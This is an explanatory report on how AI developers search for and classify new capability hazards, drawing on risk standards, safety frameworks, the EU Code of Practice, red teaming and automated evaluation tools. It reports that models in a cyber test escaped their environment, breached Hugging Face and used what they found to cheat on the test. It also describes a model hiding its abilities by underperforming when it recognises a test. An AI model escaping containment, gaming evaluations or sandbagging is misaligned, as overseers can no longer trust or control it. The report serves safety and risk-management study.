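# How AI developers find, record and confirm new capability hazards

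## What a capability hazard is and when it is new

A capability hazard is something an AI model can do that could become a source of serious harm, whoever or whatever uses it. The term applies to the work of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their new models regularly gain abilities that earlier ones lacked, and some of these can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair it or break into it. Developers test for the dangerous abilities they expect, but they also have to notice the ones they did not expect, record them, check that they are real, and report them before the next model makes the report out of date.

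Much of the vocabulary comes from industries with long experience of dangerous machinery. The core terms come from two international standards: ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, and ISO 31000, which covers every kind of risk an organisation can face. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares AI developers' practice with both standards and finds that it often doesn't match them.

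### Seven terms, one example

A capability is something a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, whether or not it does so unasked. For example, a model might be able to imitate anyone's written style after reading a few of their e-mails. A propensity is something the model tends to do. A model that imitates people only on request and a model that signs other people's names to messages without being asked have the same capability but different propensities.

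ISO defines a hazard as a source of potential harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a property, condition or state that can cause harm once something activates it, giving high voltage and pathogens as examples. The imitation skill is more like high voltage than a pathogen. It is nearly always useful, for instance to an assistant who drafts a director's letters, but it is a hazard because a fraudster can use it too.

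Calling something a hazard doesn't specify how likely or severe the harm would be. Risk includes both: Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That includes opportunities as well as losses, and even a late product launch counts as a risk. The narrower definition is more useful for severe harm, and the EU's AI Act also refers to probability and severity. If the developer restricts the imitation feature to customers whose identity it has checked, the risk falls but the hazard remains.

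A threat model describes, step by step, how the capability could lead to harm and through whom. In this example, a thief collects a hospital director's public letters, has the model write a payment order in the same style, and sends it to the accounts office, where a clerk pays. The vulnerability is the weakness this route depends on, which here is the hospital's rule that one e-mail is enough to release a payment. Vulnerabilities can also be in software or in a model's own safeguards. If the money leaves the account, that is an incident. If the bank holds the transfer in time, it is a near miss. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments for AI developers, defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. The Code uses the term "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling" because the latter has a special meaning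 in cybersecurity.

These distinctions matter because of how developers set their limits. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly have no such figures. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a threshold is a proxy that captures the possibility of harm but often neglects circumstances outside the model. In the example, it would measure how well the model imitates the director but would not account for the hospital's payment rule.

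### Why nobody can write the full list in advance

Classical hazard analysis starts from a system's intended purpose. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take a design parameter, such as the flow through a pipe, apply guidewords like "no", "more" and "less", and work out the causes and consequences of each deviation from the design intent. This is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single design intent. The same model drafts contracts, tutors children and writes code, and other companies adapt it and build it into products that its developer may never see. Developers must therefore also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, but the methods for doing so remain immature. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

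Models also acquire their abilities without anyone specifying them. Developers train a language model to predict the next word across a large and varied body of text. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, that training alone produced models that converse at length, write working code and score highly in school and undergraduate examinations. By default, a model trained to understand programs thoroughly also learns how they fail.

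*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gave two reasons to expect surprises from frontier models in particular. More capable models do well at a wider range of tasks, so they could cause harm in more ways, and researchers understand them less well because they are less familiar. The paper also noted that causing harm on a very large scale is hard, and that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it. A long list of capability hazards therefore doesn't mean that catastrophes will follow, but an ability that removes one of the obstacles to large-scale harm deserves attention, even if it looks modest in isolation.

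### Where scanning fits

Ziosi and colleagues, adapting ISO 31000, divide risk management into five stages. Planning sets the scope and the acceptable level of risk. Identification finds and describes the risks, analysis estimates their likelihood and severity, evaluation compares those estimates with the criteria set in planning, and mitigation reduces any risks that are too high. "Risk evaluation", which means judging whether a risk is acceptable, is different from a "model evaluation", which is a test of the model. Most model evaluations provide evidence for the analysis stage.

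Scanning is a repeated, organised search for hazards, including those not yet on any list. It belongs to the identification stage, but other stages also affect what is found. Decisions at the planning stage determine which experts a developer hires and which tests it builds, so nobody may be looking for a harm outside the scope. Later stages produce findings that no one was seeking, such as a strange transcript from a test of something else or a complaint from a customer. The *Code of Practice* accordingly treats the stages as a loop. Its signatories commit to lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they may define by elapsed time, training compute, user access or the tools available to the model. They run the full process before a model goes on the market, and if the risks are unacceptable, they start again from identification.

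### Safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

Two kinds of document govern most of this work. The older kind is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it assesses and how it responds to them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 the evaluation organisation METR had counted twelve. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily and can change them; Anthropic's reached version 3.4 in July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on these frameworks.

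The EU Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties are mandatory. The Commission accepts the Code as adequate for this purpose, although the Code says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The chapter's chairs drafted it with some 5 to 15 companies in mind. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, with xAI signing only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed the Code.

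The Act's duties for these providers began in August 2025 without penalties. The Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines only since 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market.

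The Code's most important feature for new hazards is that it requires signatories to look beyond the four risks it names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Besides assessing those four, signatories must compile their own list of other possible systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society.

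### Five ways a hazard can be new

A developer's latest assessment is a workable baseline for deciding whether a capability hazard is new. The hazard is new when the tests, threat models and safeguards behind that assessment no longer cover what the model can do, or might do, in its present setting. Criminals may already know about a hazard that is new to the developer, and a familiar hazard can be far more dangerous than a new one.

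The *Code of Practice* contains roughly the opposite test, for when a model brings nothing new. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, if the model scores at most negligibly higher on the relevant benchmarks, and if there is no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. There are five ways to fall outside such an assessment, and each requires different work.

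The simplest kind of new hazard is a higher level of capability in a domain the developer already monitors. OpenAI's safety framework has two thresholds per domain: "High" for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for those that create a qualitatively new threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI already had the domain, staff and threshold in place, but it still had to measure the capability and decide whether its safeguards were adequate for the higher level.

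Sometimes a familiar harm comes about by a new route. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had left their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. Computer break-ins are a familiar harm, but a threat model that starts with a criminal choosing a target does not describe this one, which began inside a developer's own laboratory. When the route is new, a developer has to rewrite its threat model, even if it measured the capability accurately.

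A hazard in a wholly new domain is harder to catch because the developer has no threshold, no test and perhaps no specialist on staff. The mathematical weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 come close to this, since they fall between cybersecurity, which most frameworks cover, and pure mathematics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A hazard in an unexplored field will usually fail the "measurable" criterion because nobody has built a way to measure it. For areas somebody has already thought of, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly addresses this with "Research Categories", which could pose severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria, and in which the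 company invests in threat models and test methods.

An old model can also become more dangerous without any change to its parameters if a developer connects it to a web browser, a payment system or laboratory equipment, or gives it more computing power at run time so that it can reason for longer or work as many copies in parallel. The *Code of Practice* calls these additions affordances and lists them separately from capabilities and propensities. Its "similarly safe" test does not name them among the differences to check, and covers them only through a closing clause about other reasonable grounds for concern. Ziosi and colleagues see the same gap in developers' frameworks, which focus on capabilities and propensities and treat affordances and the context of deployment less systematically. To find these hazards, developers have to retest models they consider finished.

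Finally, a new propensity can turn a harmless ability into a hazard. A model's ability to recognise when people are testing it matters little by itself. If a later version also tends to underperform in tests, the same ability can conceal every other dangerous ability the model has. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers propensity at one of its thresholds, which concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The evidence it lists as likely to be necessary at that point includes evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. When a new propensity creates a hazard, harm no longer requires a person who wants it, even though the model's capabilities may not have grown. Tests of capability alone will therefore miss the change.

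### Borderline cases

Real events can fall into more than one category. The Hugging Face break-in involved a domain that OpenAI already monitored, a route that started in a test environment, and cheating behaviour by the models. CSIS likewise treats it as a case of both misalignment and dangerous capability. There is little point in choosing one label, because an event that is new in three respects needs three pieces of follow-up work, and a developer that files it under "cyber" alone will probably follow up only on the domain.

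A better test may reveal something that an old model could do all along. If capability means what a model can do when set up well, the capability is not new, and the earlier test was too weak to find it. Tests can easily miss capabilities because testers may allow a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will. The finding still counts as a new hazard, because the developer's assessment was wrong and the people relying on it were exposed. It is worth recording separately that the test was at fault and the model had not changed, since other results from the same test may also be wrong.

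The hardest case is a skill that trained experts already have and that a model makes easier for others to use. This is a new hazard in the sense defined above if the model changes who can carry out the steps of a threat model, because people can then cause a known harm that they could not cause before. It is not new if the model merely repeats what any library offers. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, rates a model's contribution to weapons of mass destruction as low if the model responds with information that is already public. The *Code of Practice* counts a significant lowering of the barriers to entry for malicious actors as part of the risk, for weapons and cyberattacks alike. Anthropic has one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses by significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, and another for "novel" weapons, where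 the model would replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. "Novel" there describes the weapon, so a model that lets more people make a non-novel weapon still creates a new hazard.

Thresholds occasionally specify how cheap a capability must be. Anthropic would regard AI research as automated if, among other possibilities, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. More often, whether a capability is cheap enough to count as new depends on the baseline, which may be human performance, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline is whatever rivals already sell, a skill that every company makes slightly cheaper each quarter never counts as new. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic in which the total risk climbs unnoticed. Fixing the baseline at a particular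 date avoids this. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with biological and chemical threats to the help available from 2021 tools, and Anthropic assesses whether its models could replace leading weapons specialists relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

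## Finding hazards by starting from possible harms

Analysts can search for capability hazards by starting with something terrible that could happen in the world. They work out what would have to come before it, and continue backward until they reach an ability that a model might supply. In the hospital fraud, they would start with the stolen money and work back to the model's skill at imitating a director's letters.

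The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that analysts may start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, or from a capability that people might misuse, and that good threat modelling usually combines the two. Meta starts from disasters in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, arguing that the outcomes it wants to prevent will change more slowly than models' abilities, so a framework built around those outcomes should stay usable for longer.

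### The procedure in the EU Code

Under the *Code of Practice*, signatories first compile their own list of possible systemic risks across five broad areas, from public health to society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, the concentration of power, and threats to economic security and non-human welfare.

Some of the information for this list concerns the model itself or similar ones, such as reports of incidents and near misses. Some comes from the EU's AI Office, which oversees these providers, and its scientific panel. The rest is "model-independent information", meaning evidence that isn't tied to one model. The Code suggests eight ways to gather it:

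- web searches
- literature reviews
- market analyses, for instance of what other companies' models can do
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- historical incident data
- forecasts of general trends, such as computing power and energy use
- interviews or panels with experts
- interviews, surveys and consultations with the public

Next, signatories analyse the nature of each candidate risk. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Six further characteristics count towards classifying a risk as systemic, including that the harm arrives too fast for safeguards, is hard to reverse, or can be caused by only a few people.

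Signatories also analyse where the risk would come from, and at this step they begin to examine the model itself. The Code's open-ended list of possible sources includes fourteen kinds of capability, from offensive hacking to long-term planning, along with propensities, affordances and circumstances such as the number of users.

This analysis can remove real hazards from the list. Suppose fraudsters can imitate the hospital director just as well with a small, old model that anyone can download. The fraud still costs hospitals money, but a signatory could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models and so isn't systemic.

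Signatories add the four risks that the Code names in advance, including weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation, whatever the analysis finds. They then write scenarios describing how each risk on the list might materialise. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail but doesn't specify either.

A signatory has some reason to keep the list short, because every risk on it requires further work: model evaluations, a risk model, an estimate of probability and severity, and criteria for what is acceptable. But signatories must also keep track of their key decisions and give the AI Office this information on request. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule. A developer could leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and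 would have to document why. Scientists agree on little in this field, so the rule would keep most risks on the list and make the work expensive, but it would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave a risk out.

Campos and colleagues divide risk identification into three parts. Developers collect known risks from the literature, look for unknown ones through open-ended testing, and model how each could lead to harm. For the modelling, they use two types of diagram from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree follows the consequences of an initial event, while a fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. Developers can do most of this work before the final training run because it doesn't require a finished AI model.

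### Where the candidates come from

Horizon scanning is a systematic search of information sources for weak signals, which are early signs of important developments. It can reveal opportunities as well as threats. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025), a review that draws on a Brazilian public-health project, includes better ways to detect disease and develop vaccines among a scan's possible findings.

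For AI hazards, a weak signal might be a trade newsletter's report that more hospitals now release payments on the basis of a single e-mail. This makes an existing capability more dangerous, even though no model has changed and no harm has occurred yet. A scan produces a list of such signals, and somebody still has to check each one. The main difficulty is the amount of material to search. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) locates the emerging signals in "grey literature", the very large body of material from outside the academic journals. Unlike a team looking for new diseases, which can skip news about payment systems, a team looking for hazards from a general-purpose model has no obvious field to skip.

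Literature reviews catalogue risks that somebody has already described. One such catalogue, the AI Risk Repository, draws on 74 existing frameworks and contains 1,725 risks, most of which fit into 24 categories. Nobody can investigate that many at once, but expert panels can help rank them.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this with the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons before revising their own. Anonymity weakens the influence of status, and exchanging reasons clears up disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated the 24 categories. For each, they estimated the chance of catastrophic harm (such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion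 in losses) within five years if organisations take no further measures against AI risks. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 categories, and 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

The researchers gave the experts a list to rate, so the study ranked risks without looking for new ones. A Delphi study can search for hazards if its first round asks an open question. It can also help identify which capability would make a given harm more likely. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of deploying malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. Testers then know what to measure. A general-purpose model is hard for any panel to assess, though, because few people can judge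 weapons, elections and bank fraud equally well.

### Techniques borrowed from engineering

Engineers have more structured methods. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from established industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. They concluded that these techniques will certainly not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI, but that companies should still take the simple step of learning from them. Five techniques for finding hazards differ in where they start and in how general-purpose models affect their use.

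| Technique | What analysts do | What they obtain | Where general-purpose AI strains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Apply guidewords such as "more" or "less" to each design parameter | Deviations from the design intent, with causes and consequences | The model has no single design intent |
| Structured what-if technique (SWIFT) | Ask "what if" questions, with prompts about timing, amount and so on | Risks, their sources and existing controls | The range of possible questions has no natural limit |
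| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Divide a system into elements and ask how each could fail | Failure modes, with causes, effects and controls | A neural network doesn't divide into parts that fail separately |
| Fishbone analysis | Start from an event and work backward | A diagram of possible causes | It handles non-linear interactions badly, such as competition between companies |
| Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Examine how people and machines control a system | Control actions that could make the system unsafe | The control arrangements differ in every product built on the model |

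FMEA is also limited because it looks for failures, while many of the worst hazards come from a model that works very well. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, distinguish hazards of incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. They expect the larger harms to come from competence, which is also harder to test for because nobody can list every unwanted success in advance. The two can combine, as when a model plans skilfully but overlooks the side effects of its plan.

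STPA is better suited to accidents that can happen without any part breaking. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of capability thresholds and model evaluations.

### Sampling the hazards of a general-purpose model

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, and propose a way of sampling them. They sort the characteristics of an AI system and its surroundings, which they call aspects, into four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances, and the areas of life where harm would occur. Each category branches into narrower groups and then into individual hazards. The entries at the lowest levels are examples, and assessors add their own for the system they are assessing.

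Assessors then consider one aspect at a time, hold the others fixed, and ask what would become possible if that aspect reached the highest level plausible for the system. When they start from possible harms, the aspect might be a society's ability to tell true information from false. If that ability weakens, a model could deceive far more people even if the model itself has not improved.

Some hazards appear only when aspects combine. Knowledge of cybersecurity, strong reasoning and privileged access to a network might together enable an attack that no two of them could. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, because fifty aspects form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors examine pairs and, for larger groups, rely on known or imagined threats.

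In the final step, assessors trace forward from a capability to its possible harms and backward from a harm to whatever might enable it. Tracing backward can show that a harm requires an ability nobody has tested, and tracing forward can reveal a harm that wasn't on the list.

The method favors breadth over depth. Its inventors defend this as preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". This makes sense for deciding what to investigate, but a developer deciding whether to release a model will need a more detailed analysis of the few hazards that matter most.

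### A worked example in Meta's manner

Meta's framework shows how a company can turn such an analysis into tests. Meta announced the current version in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Its analysts define a catastrophic outcome, find causal pathways that could lead to it, and describe these as threat scenarios. They then identify what a model would have to be able to do in each scenario and test for those capabilities.

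One of the outcomes Meta considers is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through fraud, extortion and scams. Criminals could cause this in several ways, such as stealing a large sum at once, as in the hospital case but on a larger scale, or taking smaller amounts from a huge number of people. Meta describes a scenario of the second kind, in which AI automates every stage of a long scam, from choosing victims to moving the money, at a much lower cost than would be feasible without frontier AI.

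The analysts then look for what limits the criminals today. A scam that takes weeks of conversation needs a person for each victim or group of victims, so human labour limits how many people a gang can cheat. A model would remove that limit if it could run a very large number of believable accounts and handle the payments with little human help, so these are the enabling capabilities.

Meta plans an evaluation for each capability that could remove such a bottleneck, with a level of performance that would count as high risk, but does not describe the tests. One possible test would have the model hold many long conversations with simulated customers, and measure how consistent it stays and how often a person has to step in. This would measure the labour saved, which is the link in the chain that matters, without involving real victims.

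For its other cybersecurity outcomes, Meta starts with simple hacking exercises and allows the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate stays below 75% in every category of exercise, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and holds back that deployment until it has run harder, more realistic tests.

Meta applies this process only to outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, not achievable in the same way with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harms that build up gradually may not qualify, and Meta assigns them to other safety processes. "Plausible" also means that Meta can simulate at least one scenario leading to the outcome, so a danger that nobody knows how to simulate doesn't qualify, much as it would fail OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable. Meta does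 list some outcomes for further research until it can measure them rigorously.

For loss of control over AI systems, Meta departs from its own method because many of the eventual harms may not be foreseeable. It starts instead from the failure of two existing safeguards: the ability to understand a model before deployment and the ability to oversee it in operation. Many possible disasters would involve one of these failures. This approach is sensible for harms that nobody can describe, but it works only where analysts can name a safeguard that would have to fail for most of those harms to occur.

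### How much such a search misses

A list built from imagined harms is limited by what the people making it can imagine. Meta concedes in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated all threat scenarios and that there may always be "unknown unknowns".

Companies developing similar technology have drawn up different lists of hazards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, compared the safety frameworks of five American and British developers as of late 2025. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control, which was one of xAI's two main risks. Google DeepMind's included harmful manipulation. Anthropic had considered including highly persuasive models but left them out because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. The differences therefore don't all come from a lack of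 imagination, but they show that whether a hazard is listed depends partly on who draws up the list.

The best measurement of what these methods miss comes from health care. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day for a service that monitors patients on blood thinners. Two groups of five staff with matching professional backgrounds worked from the same diagram of the service, with the same facilitators. The group using SWIFT listed 61 risks in two hours, and the group using a healthcare version of FMEA listed 72 in six. Each group missed more than half of the risks the other found, and neither list overlapped much with the risks the service had already identified through incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings.

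If the two groups had searched independently, the share of one group's list that the other group also found would be a rough estimate of how much of the full set the other group can find. Here that share is less than half. Obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, so the true share is probably lower. The study covered only one clinic and had different people in each workshop, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the participants. Potts and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which two teams applied the same method, FMEA, to the same process and found few of the same risks, so the participants evidently matter.

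No study seems to have measured this for general-purpose AI. The clinic's work fitted on a seven-part diagram and the staff knew that work well, so there is little reason to expect a better result for a model that people use for almost everything.

Ziosi and colleagues list several open problems that make the search for hazards harder for AI. Incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract publicity, and they contain nothing about events without precedent. Many harms emerge only after other companies have built the model into products, long after the developer's first assessment. Existing techniques also capture complex interactions and unknown risks poorly. They class all of these problems as conflicts between frontier AI and traditional risk management, as opposed to failures to apply methods that already work, which would imply that applying the old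 techniques more diligently will not be enough.

Defenders of the approach reply that taxonomies stop analysts from forgetting what others have already thought of, and that a taxonomy based on the properties of AI systems, like that of Wisakanto and colleagues, can also prompt new ideas. But according to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett warn that taxonomies take a long time to develop and can give a misleading sense of completeness.

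People on a diverse panel worry about different things, so they notice different risks. In the clinic results, each group found dozens of risks that the other had missed. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers also consult experts from fields outside the risks they currently cover. A larger panel is less useful if the questionnaire has no place to record some harms. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but their severity scale covered only harms to people and society. They told the experts to adapt the column on human rights, and several replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a judgement of the risk.

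Repeating the search for harms gives developers another chance to find what they missed. Meta holds periodic workshops to look for new outcomes and scenarios, reviews its framework at least once a year, and has now added loss of control. Repeating the search can also reveal new routes to a known harm. Campos and colleagues give the example of biological weapons. Analysts had considered what a model might have learned about biology in training, but once models could take in very long documents, they could also help an attacker by drawing on material they read during use.

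## Finding hazards by exploring the model

Testers can also start their search for hazards from the model. They try it on many kinds of tasks to see what it can do, then ask whether any of those abilities could lead to serious harm. In the hospital fraud example, they would first discover that the model is good at imitating people's writing, then work out how someone could use that skill to steal the money.

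Most safety tests are fixed tests for a named danger. Each has a set list of tasks, a scoring method, and a score that counts as worrying, such as Meta's 75% success rate on hacking exercises. Because the tasks stay the same, developers can compare models and notice if a new version gets worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as the company's way of measuring known risks. Open-ended testing has no set questions or predefined harm, so it can find things nobody was looking for, but its results are harder to compare because no two searches test the same things.

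The *Code of Practice* requires, under Measure 3.2, that model evaluations include open-ended testing that aims to identify "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This requirement applies only to the analysis of each systemic risk already on a signatory's list, and its purpose is to understand that risk better. A signatory could therefore explore widely within cyber offence and never look outside its list. If a surprise in a cyber test points to some other harm, though, it ought to lead to a new entry on the list. Measure 3.2 does not specify how much open-ended testing is enough.

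### Experts without a target

Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model or find its weaknesses. They usually have a target, such as getting help with a weapon, but in open-ended red teaming they don't.

Suppose a developer lends its new model to a bank's fraud investigator for two weeks. She starts with her ordinary work and notices that a memo the model drafted sounds exactly like her manager. She tries again with fewer samples of the manager's writing, then with samples from a stranger, and then asks for the stranger's reply to an awkward question the stranger never answered. She chooses each step based on what she saw in the last one, which a fixed test doesn't allow. Because she knows how payment offices work, she also recognizes that a criminal could use this skill to impersonate a manager and get a payment approved. A novelist might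 find the same skill and not see the hazard.

People already explore new models like this for fun. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, point out that users found some well-known failures by trial and error, such as miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Exploring a model well enough to find hazards takes time, generous access to the model and the right experts, and it isn't obvious in advance who they are.

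### What developers have committed to

Few developers promise to explore their models for new hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria are based on the proposals of Campos and colleagues, and one group covers the identification of unknown risks.

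For full marks, a framework must commit the company to a dedicated pre-release process for finding risks nobody has identified. These can be risks in new domains or new ways of causing a known harm. The framework must also explain what time, resources and access the testers get, what expertise they need, and why these are adequate. Internal testing counts for 70% of the score and third-party testing for 30%. A score of 10% means the framework barely mentions the issue.

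Amazon scored highest, with 10%. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, and NVIDIA scored 7% each, with 10% for internal testing and nothing for third parties. The other nine scored zero: Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Even the three that scored had written very little. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.) Eleven of the twelve also scored zero for feeding red-team findings back into their risk models, so they had no published procedure for using what they found.

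These scores barely affect the overall ranking. Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total mark, and unknown risks make up a fifth of that, so they are worth five points in a hundred. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on unknown risks but still lead the ranking with 34% and 33%.

The study covers what companies promise in one kind of document, which can differ from what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because outsiders can't tell whether the practice continued. They also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, not the version 3 series that began in February 2026. Meta scored zero for exploratory testing but 63% for monitoring novel risks after release. The zeros are still informative because a company that hasn't promised exploratory testing can drop it when a deadline approaches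 without breaking its own policy.

### Letting one model explore another

Expert time is scarce, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Lu and colleagues' method, Automated Capability Discovery, uses a "scientist" model to invent tasks and a "subject" model to attempt them. The same model can fill both roles.

The method keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist looks at a random sample from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as computer code with instructions and a way of scoring the answers. It checks the proposal for mistakes and makes it harder or easier depending on how well the subject performs. The scientist then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". If the task is kept, the subject attempts it several times.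 A program marks the answers to tasks that have only one correct answer, and a judge model marks the rest. Tasks that the subject consistently solves go into the archive as capabilities, and those it consistently fails go in as failure modes.

After thousands of rounds, software groups similar tasks into clusters. The scientist goes through each cluster, picks out surprising results, and writes a report for people to read. Lu and colleagues found that the examples people chose were still better than those in the automated report. They recommend the method as a supplement to existing safety tests.

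In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o played both roles for 5,000 rounds. It produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, from puzzles and programming to legal interpretation, at about $0.10 per task. One surprising result was that GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple changes to a sentence in sequence. Around 20% of its proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

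Lu and colleagues asked people recruited online to check the results. These reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their marks agreed well with the automated ones, with an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 balances false alarms against misses, and 1 is perfect). The automated marks were slightly too generous, and agreement was lower on the hardest tasks.

One of the successes the paper showcases illustrates how errors go unnoticed. The task describes three flat views of a solid object, but the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no such object exists. GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid, which would look like a plain triangle from the front, and the paper presents this answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

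The choice of scientist also matters a lot. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced the previous scientist and GPT-4o remained the subject, it produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters, more than twice as many as before. Some were stranger, such as a language for a species that navigates by echoes. Part of the difference may come from the filter, because each scientist decides what counts as new. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists, much as a developer would want more than one kind of expert on a panel.

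All these tasks were short text exercises for models that are long out of date. Current models work as agents for hours, and searching tasks that long would cost far more per attempt and make the results harder to grade.

### Automated auditors

Automated Capability Discovery mainly tests what a model can do, while Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, mainly tests what a model tends to do. A person writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates the surroundings, including files and tools, and holds a long conversation with the target model. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores each transcript, and researchers read the ones that stand out.

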